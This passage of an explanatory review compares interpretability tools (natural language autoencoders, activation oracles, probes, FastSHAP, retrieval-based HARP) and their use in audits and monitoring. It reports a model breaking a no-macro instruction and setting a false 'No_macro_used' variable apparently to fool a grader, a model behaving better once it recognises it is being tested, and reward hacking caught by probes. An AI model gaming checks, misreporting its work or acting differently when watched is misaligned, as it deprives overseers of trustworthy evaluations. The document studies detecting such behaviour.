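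Training on the experiments worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behavior, and both came close to Opus 4.8's score. They then compared training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on their own behavior with training them on each other's. Each model predicted the other's behavior as accurately as its own. This suggests that the CHIVE-trained models learned how their targets tend to behave without any special access to their own internals. Li, Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that copies of a target explain it best.

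### Why audits succeed where prediction fails

The audits and CHIVE require different information. In the Taboo audits, an auditor could find the secret word by looking for a concept that the prompt didn't explain. The reward-model biases in the auditing game stood out in the same way.

In CHIVE, the cause is usually visible in the prompt. For example, the prompt shows that Gemma's function has parameters called "max" and "min", so an explanation that only mentions them adds nothing. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing whether those names caused the error. A tool can therefore be good at revealing hidden content and still be useless for this kind of prediction. The two kinds of test also have different baselines, because the conversation alone gives a predictor a good chance of being right in CHIVE but reveals little about a well-hidden objective.

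Bazzani and Mossing found a similar divide with a single set of NLAs. The model they used, Qwen3-8B, can't reliably infer a writer's native language or a book's period from a text when asked. It did better for almost every wording of the question when given NLA explanations of its activations instead of the text. The explanations contained information that the model represented but could not readily report.

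The researchers also tested whether explanations could show why the model had made a mistake. Qwen read 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen chose the marked answer, the researchers removed the mark to see whether it had influenced the choice. A judge then used the NLA's explanation to try to tell errors influenced by the mark from other errors. The judge's performance barely changed after the first 100 rounds of NLA training, and none of the researchers' improvements to the method raised it much.

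Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done on a different prompt. Denamganaï's experiment with hints is evidence against this, because a linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation even though the NLA's explanations left it out.

Karvonen and colleagues regard the CHIVE result as a bad sign for using activation explanations when researchers can't test a behavior by editing the prompt, for example to find out whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed what a model did. The result doesn't show that the explanations are useless in such cases. It also isn't evidence against the rabbit and penalty experiments, because CHIVE didn't allow interventions.

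### When a closer activation gives a worse match in behavior

A smaller reconstruction error doesn't guarantee more similar behavior. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and only the second affects the output. The target is (10, 1), and two reconstructions are available:

| Reconstruction | Squared error | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 0) | 1 | Wrong |
| (6, 1) | 16 | Right |

The reconstruction with the smaller error gets the output wrong, because it misses the one number that matters.

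Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) found this problem in two language models in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They asked the models whether a story's author had acted wrongly, with and without a user's suggestion that the author had. The suggestion reduced a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but the model often didn't mention the suggestion.

The researchers trained a small network to edit the activations from one version of the prompt so that the model would behave as if it had received the other. One version of the network learned to match the other prompt's activations, and another learned to match the model's next-word probabilities. They scored both by how much of the difference in those probabilities the edit removed:

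recovery = 1 − (difference after the edit / difference before the edit)

On the DeepSeek model, the network trained on probabilities recovered 47.8%, while the one trained on activations recovered 20.4%, even though it matched the activations more closely. On Google's Gemma-4-E4B, training on activations could make the recovery negative, meaning that the edit moved the model's behavior further from the target.

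The comparison isn't quite even, because the network trained on probabilities could edit every token, while the other edited only the final question and the response. Neither network is an NLA, so the gap may be a different size for NLAs. Still, the result is a reason to test NLA reconstructions by their effect on the model's output as well as by their FVE.

Im and colleagues then used the edits to look for where the suggestion had its effect. The most influential tokens were often in the final question or were spaces, line breaks and punctuation in the response, where a reader would have little reason to look for the suggestion's influence. To check this, they copied the activations at those tokens from the other version of the prompt into the original models. This recovered 16.2% of the difference in Gemma and 19.3% in the DeepSeek model, several times as much as copying activations at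 the same number of random tokens.

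## When is a fast, readable explanation worth its loss of exactness?

Shapley values explain a model's prediction by dividing it among the inputs, such as an applicant's income and postcode. They don't describe activations, but researchers can calculate them exactly and measure how much exactness a faster method loses.

### The price of an exact answer

The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Let v(S) be the model's prediction when it knows only the inputs in the group S. The Shapley value of input i is the average change in the prediction when i joins a group of other inputs:

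φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S + i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum covers every group S that leaves out i. Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the size of the group, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups of that size.

Suppose the loan network outputs 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and looks only at the postcode. Half of all applicants live in the favored district. For an applicant who lives there and has a steady income, the prediction is 0.5 when the network knows nothing, 0.5 when it knows only the income, and 1 when it knows the postcode, with or without the income. The values are therefore

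income = ½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

postcode = ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5

They add up to 0.5, the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction. The explanation is short and exactly right about the network.

The difficulty is the number of groups. Two inputs form 4 groups, counting the empty one, but 20 inputs form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and the model must run at least once for each group. A photograph divided into 14 × 14 squares has 196 inputs and about 10⁵⁹ groups.

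### FastSHAP

Researchers usually estimate Shapley values by sampling. KernelSHAP, a popular method, runs the model on randomly selected groups of features and finds the values that best fit the results, repeating the process for every prediction. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a network to estimate all of an input's Shapley values in one pass. Such an explainer is called amortized because the computation used to train it is spread over all later explanations.

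Training doesn't require any exact Shapley values. At each step, the researchers draw an example and a random group S, and adjust the explainer to reduce

loss = (v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ)², summed over the inputs i in S

Here v(∅) is the prediction with no inputs known, and φ̂ᵢ is the explainer's estimate for input i. The estimates for a group should add up to the change the group makes to the prediction. The theory behind the method gives the most weight to very small and nearly complete groups, so these come up most often.

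The estimates for all the inputs must also add up to the full change in the prediction. If they fall short, researchers can divide the gap equally among them. For example, if three estimates sum to 0.48 but should sum to 0.60, each goes up by 0.04. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction always brings the estimates closer to the true values.

They also prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the explainer with the lowest possible loss returns the exact Shapley values. A natural language autoencoder also trains without being given correct explanations, but it has no such guarantee, since false text can produce a low reconstruction error. This difference in what the training objective rewards matters more than whether the method outputs numbers or English.

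In practice FastSHAP is still an approximation. Jethani and colleagues tested it on tables of data with 12 to 96 inputs, and expressed its accuracy as the number of model runs that a sampling method needs to do equally well. On three of the datasets, the results were:

| Sampling method | Model runs needed to match FastSHAP |
| --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP | 1,200 to 2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired samples | 250 to 1,000 |
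| Random orderings of the inputs | 300 to 1,000 |
| Random orderings with paired samples | 200 to 500 |

A sampler's estimate can keep improving with more runs, but FastSHAP's error is fixed once training ends. For the dataset with 12 inputs, the full calculation covers only 4,096 groups of inputs, so anyone who needs the exact answer for a single case can compute it.

The time savings are larger for images. FastSHAP explained 1,000 photographs from the Imagenette dataset in 0.04 minutes, while KernelSHAP took more than 18 hours. Training FastSHAP took 146 minutes, about as long as KernelSHAP would take to explain 135 photographs. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of smaller images, training took longer and the break-even point was about 1,530 images.

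Nobody can compute exact values for 196 squares, so for images the researchers hid parts of each picture and checked whether a classifier still gave its original answer. On CIFAR-10, hiding the squares that FastSHAP ranked highest changed the answer more often than hiding those chosen by the comparable version of KernelSHAP, with average agreement with the original answer of 0.42 against 0.54. When the researchers kept only the top-ranked squares, KernelSHAP did better, at 0.86 against 0.78. KernelSHAP had not run long enough to converge, and its explanations looked noisy. CXPlain, an older trained explainer, was already as fast as FastSHAP but did worse on both tests.

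### An exact answer to the wrong question

A model usually can't run with an input missing, so someone has to decide how to handle an unknown postcode. The loan calculation above used a random postcode from the whole pool of applicants. By default, FastSHAP takes into account only the values that tend to occur with the known inputs.

This choice changes the answer. Suppose 80% of applicants with a steady income live in the favored district. Knowing the income now raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.8, and the values become

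income = ½ × [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15

postcode = ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35

Both pairs of values are exact, but only the earlier pair shows that the network ignores income. Jethani and colleagues chose their default partly because it credits each input with the information it carries about the prediction. That suits someone who wants to know which facts about applicants go along with approval, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know which inputs the network uses, and more computing power wouldn't help. FastSHAP works with either definition. On a bank's marketing data, samplers needed between 200 and nearly 1,000 model runs to match it under each of three definitions.

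### What it costs to read an activation

An activation's meaning has no exact value to check an explanation against, so the choice between tools depends on how much time and compute they take, how easily people can read the results, and how easily someone can catch a mistake.

The compute needed for training varies widely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 576 chip-hours (1.5 days on 16 H100 chips), not counting the warm start, to raise the FVE of an NLA for Gemma-3-27B from 0.38 to 0.71. Training the activation oracle in *Confidence and Calibration*, for another model with 27 billion parameters, took about 36 chip-hours, a sixteenth as much.

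The computation needed to read each activation matters more to people who read many of them. Qwen2.5-7B performs roughly 7 billion multiplications to process one token. A linear probe on one of its activations adds 3,584, about a two-millionth of that. Computing the feature strengths of a sparse autoencoder with 100,000 features adds about 358 million, or 5%. Using a copy of the model as a verbalizer multiplies the work by about 500 if it writes 500 tokens about each activation.

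At 500 tokens of explanation per transcript token, a 10,000-token transcript yields 5 million tokens, which would take a person about 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full. They also rule out running an NLA on every token while a model trains, though they think probes or sparse autoencoders might be able to run at that scale.

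| Tool | Main cost | What a person reads | Room to confabulate | Available checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | Labeled examples | One score | Very little, but it may track a related property | New labeled cases; removing the direction |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large training run, then labeling | A list of features | Mostly in the labels | Testing labels on new text; suppressing features |
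| Activation oracle | Moderate training, then a short answer per question | An answer | Large, and the question supplies hints | Removing or swapping the activations; rewording the question |
| NLA | Long training, then about 500 tokens per activation | A paragraph | Large | Reading the input; repetition across tokens; editing claims |
| Attribution graph | Training transcoders, then one to two hours of reading per prompt | A diagram | Moderate, since the copy may add or skip steps | Error terms; interventions on the original model |

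Tools that produce English are convenient because readers don't have to interpret features or arrows, but the English doesn't show where each claim came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nobody can tell which part of an activation led a verbalizer to write a given phrase, while a probe's score is a simple sum that anyone can break into its terms.

Another problem with oracles is that the question suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the question shifted the scores by about 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers found such inventions harder to spot than an NLA's, and they give more weight to claims a tool makes unprompted.

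Asking the target model directly, for example whether the preceding conversation came from a test, takes less work than any of these. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the model can reread the whole conversation and draw a conclusion it had not drawn earlier, and that a deceptive model may lie. Both concerns matter most when someone suspects deception. For many other questions, asking is a sensible place to start.

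### Retrieval instead of training

Using more resources doesn't always produce a better explanation. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) treat sparse autoencoders and activation oracles as lossy databases that compress many activations and texts into a trained network. They asked what an explainer could do if it kept the original activations and texts.

The HARP method stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the surrounding text. A language model agent has to explain an activation without seeing the text behind it, but it can look up similar activations and read the passages they came from. If most of the passages are about music, the agent averages their activations to get a music direction and removes that direction from the activation being explained, as in amnesic probing. It then searches again with what is left. If the music passages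 no longer appear, it records the concept and looks for the next one, such as chart positions or production credits.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a public sparse autoencoder and a public oracle for Gemma 2 9B. Each method named five main concepts in the average activation of a short passage. HARP covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of the passages' main content as the trained tools. Between 24 and 31% of the oracle's concepts repeated earlier ones, compared with less than about 10% of HARP's. They also report that HARP was better at detecting a given concept, steering the model and revealing hidden information.

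The comparison has limits. HARP did poorly on summaries of bills before Congress until the researchers added legal documents to its database. They made no similar addition for the trained tools, although the ease of adding documents is an advantage of HARP. Naming the themes of a passage also suits a tool that retrieves passages on similar themes. Like the labelers of neurons, the agent infers what an activation means from texts with similar activations, so it can make the same mistakes.

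However, HARP's errors are easier to catch, because a user can read the passages the agent found, follow its searches and test each concept's direction as a probe. An oracle's answer offers none of these checks. On these tasks, HARP was also more accurate and took fewer resources to set up.

### Models that need no explainer

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the trade-off for high-stakes decisions and argues that people should use models they can read directly. An explanation that matched the original model in every case would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. One that matches in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the person facing a decision can't tell which group their case is in.

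Rudin also argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate, at least when the data consists of meaningful columns such as age or income. In one of her examples, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offenses predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend.

This argument is strong in the case of the loan network. A lender could replace the network with a table of points for income, debts and payment history, and an applicant could check the sum. If the table predicts repayment as well as the network does, the lender gains nothing by using the network with an explainer that might describe it wrongly.

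The argument has less force for language models, because nobody has built a readable model with similar abilities. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, see some progress on models that are interpretable by design, but "no signs" that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most capable systems. Rudin's advice also concerns whether to use an opaque model, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to choose a tool for examining one that a company has already deployed.

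Some researchers now think ordinary networks are more readable than they seemed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisits InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer seemed to mix unrelated meanings. With later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He concludes that researchers can study networks directly, without first using a second model to separate the meanings.

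He presents this as a working hypothesis, and a network of readable neurons would still leave millions of connections to explain. But it would remove one source of error, because people could read the neurons directly instead of relying on an explainer that might distort them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons, without a second model, as detectors of harmful text. The neurons needed no further training and generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

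### Judging a tool by what it helps people do

Nanda and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, want researchers to judge explainers by results on tasks rather than by approximation error. They came to this view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Their designs kept lowering the error, but they couldn't say what a lower error allowed anyone to do or how low it had to be.

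The team learned more by testing sparse autoencoders on tasks. It had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders did help the team find things nobody was looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model has learned facts about a person. The team concluded that the method was useful for discovery, but that someone with a specific question should build a dataset for it and use simpler tools.

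The main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misbehavior had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better. Even a rough idea of what was happening inside the model was enough to show that the 0% rate was misleading.

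Success on a task can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss every lie that matters. Judging by task success also undervalues basic research, whose uses are seldom clear in advance. And a tool can help people without being faithful to the model, like the arbitrary highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. Task success works best as a test when the task depends on being right about the model, for example when people use an explanation to predict the effect of an intervention.

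Anthropic uses NLAs to form hypotheses, then tests those hypotheses by slower methods. The loss of exactness is acceptable here because no conclusion depends on the NLA's text alone. This approach fails if nobody runs the slower tests, or if the tests cover only hypotheses the NLA suggested.

In the December 2026 update on his team's priorities, Lindsey says speed has become more important because capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more. He wants better ways to monitor activations while a model trains or works. He also describes a growing need to investigate real incidents and explain their causes to the public. These two jobs call for different tools, because a monitor has to be fast and a public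 account of why a model attacked someone's computers has to withstand challenge.

### Explanations and misplaced trust

A readable explanation can also make people worse at spotting errors. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations may give users unjustified confidence in a model's output, and experiments with people support the concern.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether an AI's explanations improve people's decisions in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). People judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

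Other experiments suggest that the outcome depends on how easily people can use the explanation to check the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when the maze was hard to solve but the AI's route was comparatively easy to check. People had little reason to check the route if doing so took as much effort as solving the maze.

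By that standard, a paragraph explaining an activation is risky, because checking a claim about the model's reasoning may take hours. Language models share this weakness with human readers. In the CHIVE experiments, predictors changed their estimates after reading activation explanations but became no more accurate overall. Neither experiment with people used descriptions of activations, so the size of the effect on people who read them is unknown.

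An interface could make explanations easier to check by showing each claim next to its evidence, such as a supporting sentence from the input or the result of an intervention, and marking claims that have no evidence.

### One explanation, three uses

The right tool depends on the purpose, as a case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview shows. The model was given a programming task and told not to use macros, shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of the script. Its written output gave no reason. According to the NLA's explanations, the model was thinking about a grader and meant the variable to mislead it.

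The NLA is worth using for exploration, despite its errors. Reading 50 activations produces about 25,000 tokens, which another language model can summarize quickly. If the idea about the grader is wrong, the investigators lose an afternoon. They should also ask a language model to suggest causes from the transcript alone, because this takes less work and would show whether the NLA added anything. If the explanations don't mention a grader, the investigators shouldn't rule the idea out.

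**Routine monitoring.** Suppose a company wants to catch such tricks in a million responses a day, each 1,000 tokens long. Explaining every token with an NLA would produce 500 billion tokens a day. A probe can score every token in the responses with very little compute, and nobody needs to read the scores of ordinary responses. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is exploiting flaws in how it is rewarded.

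A cheap detector still needs something behind it. If 100 of the million responses contain a trick, and the probe catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags

0.9 × 100 + 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,089 responses

and more than 99% of these are innocent. A language model could read the flagged transcripts next, at about 1,000 tokens each. For cases that remain unclear, an NLA could explain 50 tokens per response. Even if it did this for all the flagged responses, it would write about 252 million tokens, a two-thousandth of the original figure. Readability is worth paying for only at this later stage, when someone has to decide what to do about a particular response.

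The NLA's text would not be enough evidence for Anthropic to state publicly that the model had tried to deceive its grader. The model might have set the variable while intending to obey, then used a macro by mistake. To test between these explanations, investigators could run the task many times and vary the prompt. If the variable is there to fool a grader, it should appear less often when the prompt says that nobody will check for macros, whereas the change should make little difference if the variable is left over from an honest plan.

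They could also edit "mislead the grader" out of the explanation, steer the model with the resulting direction, and make the same edit to explanations of honest scripts as a control. Checking one sentence about one incident this way could take days. If the tests were inconclusive, the company should leave out the claim about the motive. It could still say that the model broke the instruction and set a false variable, because anyone can confirm that from the script.
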